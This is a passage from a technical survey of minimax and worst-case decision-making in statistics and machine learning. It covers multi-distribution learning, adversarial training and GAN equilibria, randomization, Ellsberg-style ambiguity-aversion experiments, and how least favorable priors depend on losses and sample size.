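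Sharing examples greatly reduces the number needed. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the problem of closing the gap between the known upper and lower bounds. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, solved it by showing that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently came close to the same bound. With d = 100, k = 20 and ε = 0.02, and ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing reduces the total from 5 million examples to 300,000.

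*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) explains that most of these algorithms simulate the game between a learner and an opponent who chooses the mixture. They choose which distribution to sample next as they go, so they can collect more data from the ones that turn out to be hard.

The extra cost of several distributions can be larger when the labels are only moderately noisy. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one classifier is the best possible for every distribution and that its chance of error on any input is below some limit under one half. For a single distribution and a fixed limit, about d/ε examples are then enough. For k distributions, the learner needs about

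d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

With the same numbers as before, this is 55,000 examples, compared with 5,000 for one distribution. The second term comes from checking the classifier on each distribution. Telling an error rate of 25 percent from one of 27 percent takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, and a good result on one distribution doesn't remove the need to check the others.

Zhang and colleagues' bound of (d + k)/ε² also depends on randomization, since their algorithm returns a random choice among classifiers. They prove that if the learner must return a single classifier from the original class, some problems require about dk/ε² examples, so learning the distributions together no longer reduces the number of examples needed.

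## Nonconvex models and gaps between the two orders of play, from 2019

Suppose a user can choose among three models for a population with two groups. The table gives each model's risks, along with the risks of tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two.

| Choice | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Largest risk | Average risk under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
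| Model 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model 1 or 2 at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Worst-group training selects model 3, but ordinary training wouldn't select it for any mixture of the groups. If group 1 has weight q, model 1 has average risk 4(1 − q) and model 2 has average risk 4q, and the smaller is never above 2. The lower value is therefore 2, while the upper value is 2.5. Model 3 is admissible because neither of the other models is at least as good in both groups, but it is not a Bayes rule. The proof that admissible rules are Bayes required a convex set of risk points, and three separate points do not form one.

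The coin toss closes the gap, but both groups have an average loss of about 2 only if the user tosses the coin again for each prediction. If the user tosses it once and deploys the selected model, one group has a risk of 4.

The gap also limits how much higher a robust model's average risk can be than the Bayes-optimal model's under the least favorable weights. Under those weights, the robust model's average risk is at most the upper value, and the Bayes-optimal model's is the lower value. Model 3 reaches this limit because its average risk under equal weights is 0.5 higher than the best model's.

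### One network, trained once

Neural networks can have such gaps because their risk isn't convex in their weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their average, (0, 0), always gives an output of 0. Users also normally train and deploy a single network without randomizing, so the conditions of the minimax theorems hold only on nature's side.

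The three models above could lie on a smooth curve. Let θ range from −1 to 1, and let the risks be 2.5 + 2θ − θ²/2 in group 1 and 2.5 − 2θ − θ²/2 in group 2. Model 1 is θ = −1, model 3 is θ = 0 and model 2 is θ = 1. At θ = 0 the two slopes are 2 and −2, which cancel under equal weights. In a convex problem, this would make θ = 0 the best model for that mixture. Here the mixture's average risk is 2.5 − θ²/2, so θ = 0 is the worst model, and gradient descent would move away from it.

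The same thing can happen with any smooth risks. Unless the robust network is on the boundary of the allowed weights, there is a mixture of the groups for which the weighted gradients of the group risks sum to zero at that network. But the network need not minimize the average risk on that mixture.

### Leaders and followers

When the order of play matters, a solution has to specify who moves first. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that most machine-learning problems have a natural order, in which the user picks a model and the opponent replies. If the payoff is f(x, y), the leader should minimize

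φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

and the follower should then choose a y that attains the maximum. They call such a pair a *global minimax point*. It is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the introduction, and it exists whenever f is continuous and both sets of choices are compact.

A saddle point may not exist even for simple functions. For example, f(x, y) = sin(x + y) has the same curvature in x as in y, so any point where both slopes are zero is a minimum in both variables or a maximum in both. A saddle point must be a minimum in x and a maximum in y, so f has none. Whoever moves second can set x + y to any value, so the upper value is 1 and the lower value is −1. Letting nature randomize raises the lower value to 0, but the upper value falls to 0 only if the user randomizes too.

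In other games, letting nature randomize is enough to close the gap. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example of the loss (x − y)², where the user picks x and nature picks y, both between 0 and 1. A user who guesses first should pick 1/2 and can lose 1/4, while a user who sees y first loses nothing. But if nature can choose a prior, as in Wald's game, it can give probability 1/2 to each of 0 and 1. The best guess is then 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/4, the same as the worst-case loss when the user guesses first.

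Since finding global minimax points is NP-hard in general, Jin and colleagues also define a local version. A point (x\*, y\*) is a *local minimax point* if y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y), and if, for every small enough ε, x\* is a local minimum of

max over y within ε of y\* of f(x, y).

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as robust optimization by the leader over an infinitesimally small set of replies.

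An example is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0). If the leader moves to x, the follower's best reply is y = 5x/2, which gives a payoff of 21x²/4, so the leader should stay at 0. But if y were fixed at 0, the payoff would be −x², and the leader could lower it by moving. As with model 3, the leader's choice is robust but is not a best response to the follower's choice.

Local minimax points don't always exist, and a global minimax point need not be a local one. Jin and colleagues connect local minimax points to *gradient descent–ascent*, which alternately lowers f in x and raises it in y by small steps. As the steps in y become much larger than those in x, the algorithm's stable limit points are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. With a fixed ratio of step sizes, the algorithm can converge to points that are locally optimal for neither order of play, or it can cycle.

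### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a smooth game has even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard. They therefore study approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is small enough compared with √ε, such points always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding Nash equilibria in general games, and researchers know of no fast algorithm for its hardest problems. An algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient may need exponentially many evaluations in the dimension, whereas finding an approximate local minimum of a single smooth function takes a number proportional only to 1/ε.

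Their proof used constraints that tie the players' choices together, which most training problems don't have. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed this restriction in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showing that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player can pick any point in their own cube, regardless of the other's choice. They contrast this with ordinary gradient descent, where the loss measures progress. Gradient descent–ascent has no such measure, which fits the common observation that it cycles.

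These results concern equilibria with no order of play, so they don't directly show that local minimax points are hard to find. They also describe the hardest cases. Worst-group training is easier in one respect, because its average risk is linear, and therefore concave, in the group weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the problem is concave on the maximizing side. But these algorithms typically search for points where φ is nearly flat, and such a point need not be the robust model.

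### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers often fail when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers model this as a game in which an attacker knows the classifier and the correct labels, and can move each input by at most ε. The attacker can thus produce any distribution in a Wasserstein ball that limits every move instead of the average move. The standard defense, *adversarial training*, repeatedly attacks the current classifier and trains it on the altered inputs.

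Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and means of −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The attacker can shift the means to −0.5 and 0.5. A threshold at 0 is still the best classifier, but its error rises from 16 to 31 percent. No other attack raises the threshold's error further, so the threshold and the shift form a saddle point.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, call this kind of equilibrium trivial because the attacker moves every input, even when the move makes no difference. They penalize the attacker slightly, in proportion to either the share of inputs moved or the average distance. With a penalty on the share moved, the best attack on the threshold moves only correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of it, and moves them across it. The strip between 0 and 0.5 then contains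 only inputs from the class with mean −1, so the best classifier for the attacked data changes its answer there. The old attack is no longer the best one against this new classifier.

Pinot and colleagues prove that, with either penalty, no deterministic classifier and attack are best responses to each other. Their proof assumes that the classifier thresholds a continuous function and that the data cover the whole input space. They conclude that moving second is always a strict advantage. That doesn't quite follow, because the two orders of play can have the same value without a saddle point if one player has no best choice.

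They also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better under these penalties. The randomized classifier usually applies the original one, but sometimes applies the classifier that does best against the optimal attack on the original. An attack that works on one of the two tends to fail on the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a mixture of two networks was 55 percent accurate under a strong attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training. On unaltered images, the mixture was 80 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for adversarial training. The figures under attack are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower them.

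### Randomizing, or allowing more classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both players randomize. The attacker knows the probabilities in the user's mixture but not which classifier the user will draw. If the loss is bounded and satisfies a semicontinuity condition, the upper and lower values are equal and a least favorable attacked distribution exists. An optimal mixture also exists if the classifiers' parameters form a compact set and the loss is suitably continuous in them.

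In their example, the labels −1 and 1 are equally common, and ε = 1. Inputs with label −1 are all at 0, and those with label 1 are equally likely to be at −1 or 1. One classifier predicts label 1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other predicts it only to the right of 1/2. An attacker can make either classifier wrong every time. Choosing between them at random lowers the error to 3/4, because the attacker doesn't know which way to move the inputs at 0.

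But always predicting the same label gives an error of only 1/2. No classifier can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker can move every input to 0. Adding a constant classifier to the user's options therefore closes the gap without randomization.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove this in general for two classes and zero-one loss. The attacker again moves inputs by up to ε without a penalty, while the user may assign label 1 to any measurable region. In ordinary Euclidean space, this game has a saddle point in which the user doesn't randomize. Its value is the lowest possible error in distinguishing the hardest pair of distributions the attacker can produce. The proof uses Huber and Strassen's condition, which holds for the largest probabilities the attacker can give to each event. If the classes are equally common, the value is (1 − D)/2, where D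 is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are paired with those of the other. In the example, no pair is more than 2 apart, so D = 0 and the value is 1/2.

Training usually replaces zero-one loss with a smoother one. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) extend the result to a broad class of such losses, including some that aren't convex. They let the user choose any Borel function, a class far larger than any network can represent. Every robust function then also minimizes the ordinary loss on the optimally attacked data, so it is a Bayes rule for a least favorable distribution. A single attack is optimal for all the losses they consider, whereas the least favorable prior for a coin's bias changes with the loss.

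| Result | Attacker | User's choices | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Moves inputs up to ε, with a penalty | One classifier based on a continuous function | None |
| Meunier and colleagues | Moves inputs up to ε, possibly at random | Random choice from a given family | At least approximate |
| Pydi and Jog | Moves inputs up to ε | One classifier with any measurable region | Exact |
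| Frank and Niles-Weed | Moves inputs up to ε | Any Borel function, with a smoother loss | Exact |

The assumptions also explain an apparent disagreement about attacks that transfer between classifiers. Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never optimal against any particular one. Frank and Niles-Weed find that an optimal attack in their game is the strongest possible against every robust function, and suggest that this may be why attacks transfer in practice. Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for moving inputs, so it does best to move only those that matter for the classifier it is attacking, whereas the attacker in Frank and Niles-Weed's game can move the others too without penalty.

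### Generators without an equilibrium

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator to produce realistic data and a discriminator to tell the generator's output from real data. The generator corresponds to the user's model, and the discriminator to nature. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the game has an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every input the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) show in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that an equilibrium may not exist if the generator can't do this.

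One of their cases is simple enough to work out by hand. The real data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator can produce normal data with any mean, but with a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator assigns scores D(x) whose slope is never steeper than 1, and the generator minimizes the average score of real data minus that of generated data.

If the user chooses the generator first, the best choice has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The discriminator's best reply is D(x) = |x|, which gives higher scores to points farther from zero, and the payoff is 0.80. But if the discriminator kept that function, the generator could lower the payoff by moving its mean far from zero. A mean of 3 would already lower it to −1.40.

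The lower value of this game is 0, because a generator that moves second can put all its output where the score is highest. The gap is therefore 0.80. Mixing generators closes the gap. If the user draws the generator's mean from a normal distribution with variance 3 and keeps each generator's variance at 1, the mixture's output has variance 4 and matches the data exactly.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the payoff, which it is trained to minimize. In all six experiments, the payoff fell quickly and the images got worse. So even after successful training, the generator was not a best response to the discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a *proximal equilibrium*,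 in which the discriminator may adjust a little before the generator is scored.

### Measuring the gap during training

The losses of the two networks reveal little about the progress of training, so some researchers measure how much each player could gain by deviating. For a generator g and a discriminator d with payoff F, *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) gives the definition

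DG(g, d) = max over d′ of F(g, d′) − min over g′ of F(g′, d).

This quantity is defined for a particular pair and is zero only when that pair is an equilibrium. Its first term is at least the upper value of the game and its second is at most the lower value, so the quantity is at least the gap between those values. In the three-model example, its minimum is 0.5, reached with model 3 and equal group weights. If the quantity stops falling before it reaches zero, training may have failed or the game may have no equilibrium.

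Computing the measure exactly is NP-hard. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) estimates it by training a new opponent for each player with a gradient method. It uses separate data for training the GAN, finding the opponents and evaluating the result, so that overfitting doesn't bias the estimate. But if the new opponents are not the best possible, the estimated maximum is too low and the estimated minimum too high, so the estimated gap is smaller than the true one. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports that vanishing gradients fundamentally limit this estimate, and that perturbing the networks first helps.

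### Convexity in the prediction function

A risk that isn't convex in a network's weights can be convex in the function the network computes. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, so averaging the two functions gives that function again, but averaging the weights gives (0, 0), which no longer computes it. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, use this fact to explain why training a single pair of networks often works.

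They consider games whose payoff is linear in each player's function or distribution. In their proof, they first find an equilibrium among weighted averages of the models that the networks can represent. They then show that averages of relatively few models come close to this equilibrium, and that one larger network can reproduce such an average. The larger networks therefore form an approximate equilibrium for players of limited capacity, without either player randomizing over networks.

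If there are m groups and the set of possible risks is closed and bounded, a random choice among at most m models can always close the gap. This is because the minimax point lies on the boundary of a convex set in m dimensions, and any such point is an average of at most m of the original points. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the user can average the models' predictions instead of randomizing. Suppose the outcome is 0 in group 1 and 2 in group 2, and models 1 and 2 predict 0 and 2 for everyone. Their average predicts 1, so its squared error is 1 in both groups, compared with 2 for the coin toss and 2.5 for model 3.

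Users can compute good mixtures numerically, as in the policy example from the section on estimation. For adversarial examples, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal mixture of L fixed classifiers. After T rounds, the worst-case error of the best mixture found exceeds the minimum by at most 2√(L/T) plus twice the error in computing the attacks. With three classifiers, reducing this bound to 0.05 takes 4,800 rounds even if the attacks are exact, and computing exact attacks is usually NP-hard.

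Their experiments with networks showed a smaller benefit than the theory might suggest. On CIFAR-10, training a mixture of networks raised accuracy under attack by just over one percentage point compared with adversarial training of a single network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and eight times as long with three. They ran each setup only twice and say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

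The argument from convexity is also weaker for classification than for squared error, because zero-one loss isn't convex in the prediction. Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for zero-one loss against an attacker. Pydi and Jog's theorem avoids the problem by allowing every measurable region, but a real network can represent only some of these regions. If the network's worst-case error is within g of the minimax value over all measurable regions, its error on the least favorable data is within g of the best possible. Computing g requires knowing that minimax value. Calculating the optimal attack would give the value, but Frank and Niles-Weed describe this calculation as an open problem for the smoother losses.

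## Whether worst-case choices can be told apart from choices made with a prior

A user who picks model 3 in the three-model problem of the previous section can't be minimizing an average risk, because no weights on the groups make that model best. But if a user tosses a coin between models 1 and 2, an observer who sees only the toss can't tell whether the user is guarding against the worst case or thinks the groups are equally common.

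Bayesian statisticians took up Wald's minimax rules soon after his book appeared. In a September 1951 lecture, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), I. J. Good generalized Wald's theory and related it to rational behavior. That same year, Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss. His 1954 book derived probabilities from choices by showing that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single prior. Savage hoped to justify minimax rules and other standard methods on this basis, but failed. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices that succeed at best by accident.

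Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices from which no probabilities can be inferred. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most of the people he asked preferred to bet on the first urn, whichever color won. Under a single prior, red and black in the second urn would both need a probability below 1/2, which is impossible. Some people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he pointed this out. Economists call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*.

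### A sure payment and a coin toss

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct guess of the next ball's color pays 1, and a wrong guess pays nothing. The user can also decline to guess and take a sure 0.45. The worst case is now the lowest expected payoff, because these are payoffs rather than losses.

| Choice | Expected payoff if the ball is red | Expected payoff if the ball is black | Worst case | Average under (1/2, 1/2) |
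|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Guess by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A worst-case chooser prefers the sure payment to guessing either color. No prior fits this preference, because red and black would each need a probability below 0.45, and the two must sum to 1. But the chooser can do better than the sure payment by flipping a fair coin to pick the color, which wins half the time whatever the ball's color. Guessing by coin flip is also optimal under the prior (1/2, 1/2), even though no prior fits the chooser's preference for the sure payment over either guess.

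Howard Raiffa used this argument against Ellsberg in 1961. In his view, someone who can toss a coin has no reason to pay extra for an urn with known proportions.

### When every choice fits some prior

Kuzmics (2017) generalized the point in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. Economists use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean uncertainty without known probabilities. A person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior.

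If there are finitely many states, an option that is not optimal for any prior does worse in every state than some random mixture of the available options. This follows from the separation argument behind the complete class theorem. In the urn problem, the coin beats the sure payment by 0.05 for either color. A person who can use such mixtures will therefore choose only options that are optimal for some prior, as long as their criterion rules out any option that is worse than another in every state. The worst-case criterion meets this condition.

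The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The person can randomize, and counts randomizing as protection. They judge a coin toss by its expected payoff in each state.
- They can commit to a plan before seeing the coin or any data, and will carry it out.
- They treat the whole problem as one decision.

The last assumption affects how researchers can test for ambiguity aversion. Suppose an experimenter asks two questions, "the sure 0.45 or a bet on red?" and "the sure 0.45 or a bet on black?", and then tosses a coin to decide which answer to pay out. A worst-case chooser who takes the questions one at a time picks the sure payment twice, which is not optimal under any prior. But a worst-case chooser who considers the session as a whole bets both times, because the coin toss then guarantees an expected 0.5. This chooser gives the same answers as a Bayesian with an even prior. Sophie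 Bade and others have raised this difficulty for several common experimental methods.

### Prices in place of a coin

In some problems, worst-case choices can be told apart from a Bayesian's without anyone randomizing. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. A trader may buy or sell up to one unit. A Bayesian who thinks both values equally likely buys at any price below 0 and sells at any price above it. A worst-case trader who puts the probability of 1 somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4 buys only below −1/2, sells only above 1/2, and does nothing in between. A Bayesian would not refuse to trade over a whole range of prices like this, and economists have used such inaction to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

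Now suppose the trader must act before seeing the price, by placing a *limit order* that states how much to buy or sell at each price, and that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the asset is worth. Compared with the worst-case trader's cautious order, the Bayesian's order buys an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average price of −1/4, and sells an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average price of 1/4. These extra trades balance, so the asset's value cancels out, and the Bayesian's order earns 1/8 more on average in both states. A worst-case trader will therefore not place the cautious order.

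Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a much more general version, in which the trader is also unsure how prices relate to values. If either no single price has positive probability or the trader is not risk-seeking, then any limit order chosen by a standard ambiguity-averse trader also maximizes expected utility under some prior, with the same attitude to risk. If the trader starts from a closed, convex set of priors, that prior can be chosen from the set.

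The limit order also commits the trader before the price is known. At a price of 0.2, the Bayesian's order sells, whereas a worst-case trader who had waited to see the price would do nothing. The planning and conditional versions of the Gamma-minimax criterion conflict in the same way. A trader who takes the worst case separately at each price never trades, but even this behavior could also be that of a Bayesian who believes that the asset's expected value equals its price, whatever the price turns out to be.

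### Whether the coin protects anyone

*Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) raises three problems for Raiffa's argument. Ellsberg's subjects could not choose the color freely when they compared the two urns, so they had nothing to randomize over. They might also be unable to commit to the coin's result. Once the coin has picked red, a worst-case chooser faces a bet whose worst case is 0, and would rather take the sure 0.45 or toss again.

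The remaining problem is the order of events. Raiffa fixes the color of the ball and averages over the coin, which gives 0.5 for each color. One can instead fix the result of the coin and take the worst case over the ball's color. After heads the user bets on red and the ball may be black, and after tails the reverse, so the worst case is 0 either way. Saito considers both views legitimate and finds the second more natural if the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn.

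Saito's model gives the two views weights δ and 1 − δ. For the urn, the coin is worth

δ × 0.5 + (1 − δ) × 0 = 0.5δ,

so a worst-case chooser takes it only if δ is above 0.9. Below that, the chooser takes the sure 0.45, and the choice again fits no prior. Kuzmics's theorem covers the case δ = 1. A 2020 model by Ke and Zhang also lets the value of randomizing depend on the timing.

If the coin and the ball are independent, the chance of winning is one half whichever comes first, so the second view doesn't show an error in Raiffa's arithmetic. That view makes most sense for someone who suspects that whoever controls the draw can see the coin, because randomized rules then lose their guarantee.

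Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) build a theory on the assumption that the device always resolves first. Their version of ambiguity aversion is stronger than the usual one. Under their theory, the two-question experiment works as intended, because the experimenter's coin no longer offers protection and people have no reason to combine their answers.

### Experiments with urns

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested Raiffa's argument on 364 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. Another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Each student made a single bet, on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if it was right. Because students bet only once, they had no second bet to combine with the first. Risk aversion could not affect their choices, since the only outcomes were winning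 and losing.

Like the sure 0.45, betting on white is not optimal for any prior, because it wins 49 percent of the time. Some students had a fourth option, which was to bet on green or yellow according to a coin toss. They knew the coin would be tossed after the balls were drawn, so Saito's objection about timing did not apply.

Some students also watched short videos before choosing. One explained that the coin option wins half the time whichever ball comes up. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown. For students without the coin option, the videos described an imaginary coin.

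| Videos | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against the coin | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without videos, offering the coin made no significant difference to how many students bet on white. After both videos the difference was large, 23 percent against 58. One would expect this of ambiguity-averse people who want a coin but can't hold themselves to the result of an imaginary one. The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, because the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 percent could also easily be due to chance, and the fall from 37 to 23 percent is of borderline significance.

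The videos gave students no new information about the bets or the prizes, yet they changed what students chose. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many students had not fully understood the problem, so a bet on white may be a mistake rather than a preference. They estimate that at least 23 percent of the students chose in a way that no existing model of ambiguity aversion can explain, even those in which timing matters. At most 35 percent made choices that fit ambiguity aversion but no prior, and the rest could have been maximizing expected utility.

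Other researchers have found a similar indifference to timing. In one study that Kuzmics and colleagues review, about half of the subjects made Ellsberg's choice when they could not randomize, and 25 to 29 percent did when they could. The order of the coin flip and the draw seemed not to matter to them.

A companion experiment, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), gave subjects sample draws instead of a coin. The experimenter would draw two balls from the unknown urn, replacing the first before drawing the second, and then a third ball for the bet. Each of 27 subjects stated in advance how they would bet after each possible pair of draws. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains, so the order of a mixed pair works as a fair coin. When the pair is mixed, betting on green after one order and on yellow after the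 other wins half the time, compared with 49 percent for a bet on white.

Even so, 17 subjects planned to bet on white after both mixed pairs. Counting one more who made a different mistake, two thirds chose a plan that another plan beats for every composition of the urn, except possibly when all the balls have the same color. With so few subjects, the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 83 percent. Of the 17, 15 said they would also have bet on white if there had been no draws. If the same thinking led to Ellsberg's original choices, worst-case reasoning doesn't explain those either. A worst-case chooser would always bet on the color of the first ball drawn, or always on the color of the second. If a share ω of the balls is green, either plan wins with probability ω² + (1 − ω)², which is never below one half. Either is also a Bayes rule for any prior that treats green and yellow alike.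 Three subjects chose one of these plans.

### What one choice can reveal

Choosing the coin in the urn problem is consistent with both worst-case reasoning and an even prior. A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between the coin and either guess, so choosing the coin may suggest a wish for protection but cannot establish it. Willingness to give something up for the coin would be better evidence. A worst-case chooser who can't commit alone would give up as much as 0.05 to have someone else toss the coin and place the bet, because the alternative is the sure 0.45, while a Bayesian would give up nothing.

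Taking the sure 0.45 rules out a prior only if the observer knows how the person values money. Someone who values an amount by its square root values the sure payment at 0.67 and an even bet at 0.5, and so takes the payment under an even prior. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) prove that greater risk aversion can only add to the choices that some prior explains. Even with two prizes, the observer must assume that the person believes the stated chances. Someone who suspects that the box holds more white balls than the experimenter admits could bet on white and still be Bayesian. The experiments also show that a choice that fits no prior may come from confusion rather than caution.

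Comparing choices across different sets of options reveals more. In *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, Furtado (2022) works out which patterns of preference over decision rules and experiments characterize each criterion. He compares states to consumer goods. For a Bayesian, payoffs in different states are substitutes, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate. A worst-case chooser treats them as complements and benefits only from a gain in the state where the payoff is lowest. The difference shows up when someone is offered the sure 0.45 against red alone and, on a separate occasion, against black alone, provided they don't combine the two choices.

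In practice, worst-case choices are hard to tell apart from choices made with a prior, even with many choices from each person. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the full set of axioms behind expected utility and found that people satisfy them about as well when probabilities are unknown as when they are known. There was more for other models to explain when probabilities were unknown, and the best explanation varied considerably from person to person.

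Changing the stakes can also distinguish the two. If a correct guess of red paid 2, a worst-case chooser who can randomize would guess red one time in three, which fits a prior probability of 1/3 for red. A Bayesian with an even prior would keep that prior when the stakes changed, and would always guess red.

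## Whether a least favorable prior can serve as a belief

A belief about how likely a state is should not depend on the losses, but a least favorable prior does. In the two-state problem from the introduction, where this prior is (1/2, 1/2), suppose that action A loses 10 in state 2 instead of 4. If state 1 has probability q, A now loses 10(1 − q) on average, and B still loses 1 + 2q. These are equal at q = 3/4, so the least favorable probability of state 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although nobody has learned anything new about the states.

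The least favorable prior also changes in an odd direction, making state 2 less likely even though that state has become more dangerous. This happens because the prior has to leave the user indifferent between A and B, and A would clearly be the worse choice if state 2 still had a probability of 1/2. The minimax rule itself does become more cautious, taking A with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3.

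The least favorable prior also depends on how the user measures performance. Suppose a user has an estimate of a treatment's effect, with a normal error of variance 1, and decides what share of a population to treat. If the user minimizes the largest expected regret, the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each of the effects 0.75 and −0.75. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) considers a user who instead minimizes the largest mean squared regret, for whom the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each of 1.23 and −1.23.

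Limiting the available rules has a similar effect. Suppose a normal mean lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the noise has variance 1, and the user may use only linear estimators. Their average risk depends only on the prior's mean and variance, so the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint, and the lowest average risk under it is 0.69. If the user may use any estimator, the least favorable prior for this interval also puts some probability on zero.

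### Larger samples, different priors

The least favorable prior for a coin's bias concentrates near 1/2 as the number of planned tosses grows. For a bounded normal mean, the prior can change abruptly with the number of planned observations. Suppose the mean lies between −1 and 1 and each observation has variance 1. With one observation, the least favorable prior puts all its probability on the two endpoints. With two, each endpoint is 1.41 standard errors from zero instead of 1. R-bloggers' *bounded normal mean* (2011) cites a result of Casella and Strawderman that the least favorable prior has a third point at zero when the bounds are between 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors from zero. Planning a second observation would therefore give positive probability to a mean of zero, which the prior for one observation rules out.

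*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a two-period problem about collecting data. Every least favorable prior puts all its weight on two effects of equal size and opposite sign. Their size is proportional to the experiment's standard error, so the effects shrink if both periods become more precise in the same proportion.

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a user who wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. The user receives n signals, each naming the true state with probability π, and knows only that π is between 1/2 and 1. Nature chooses π but not the state. The user then reports a probability for each state, and regret is the expected squared difference between this report and the report of someone who knew π.

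| Number of signals | Nature's choice of π |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 or 1, with equal probability |
| 2 | 1/2 with probability 0.59, 1 with probability 0.41 |
| 3 | 1/2 or a value strictly between 1/2 and 1 |
| Large n | 1/2 or a value above it by about c/√n, for a constant c |

Nature stops using perfectly reliable signals because they become too easy to recognize as the sample grows. Going from 100 signals to 10,000 cuts the informative source's advantage over a coin toss by a factor of about ten. For someone who adopted this choice as a belief, each signal would change the log odds by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so all n signals would change them by only about √n. If π is fixed at some value above 1/2, that person still learns the state eventually, but their error falls like exp(−C√n) for some constant C, while the error of someone who knows π falls exponentially in n.

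Real beliefs about an effect can depend on a trial's sample size, because researchers often plan larger trials when they expect smaller effects, so the size is some evidence about the effect. But a least favorable prior would change with the sample size in the same way even if the size were chosen at random and so gave no evidence about the effect.

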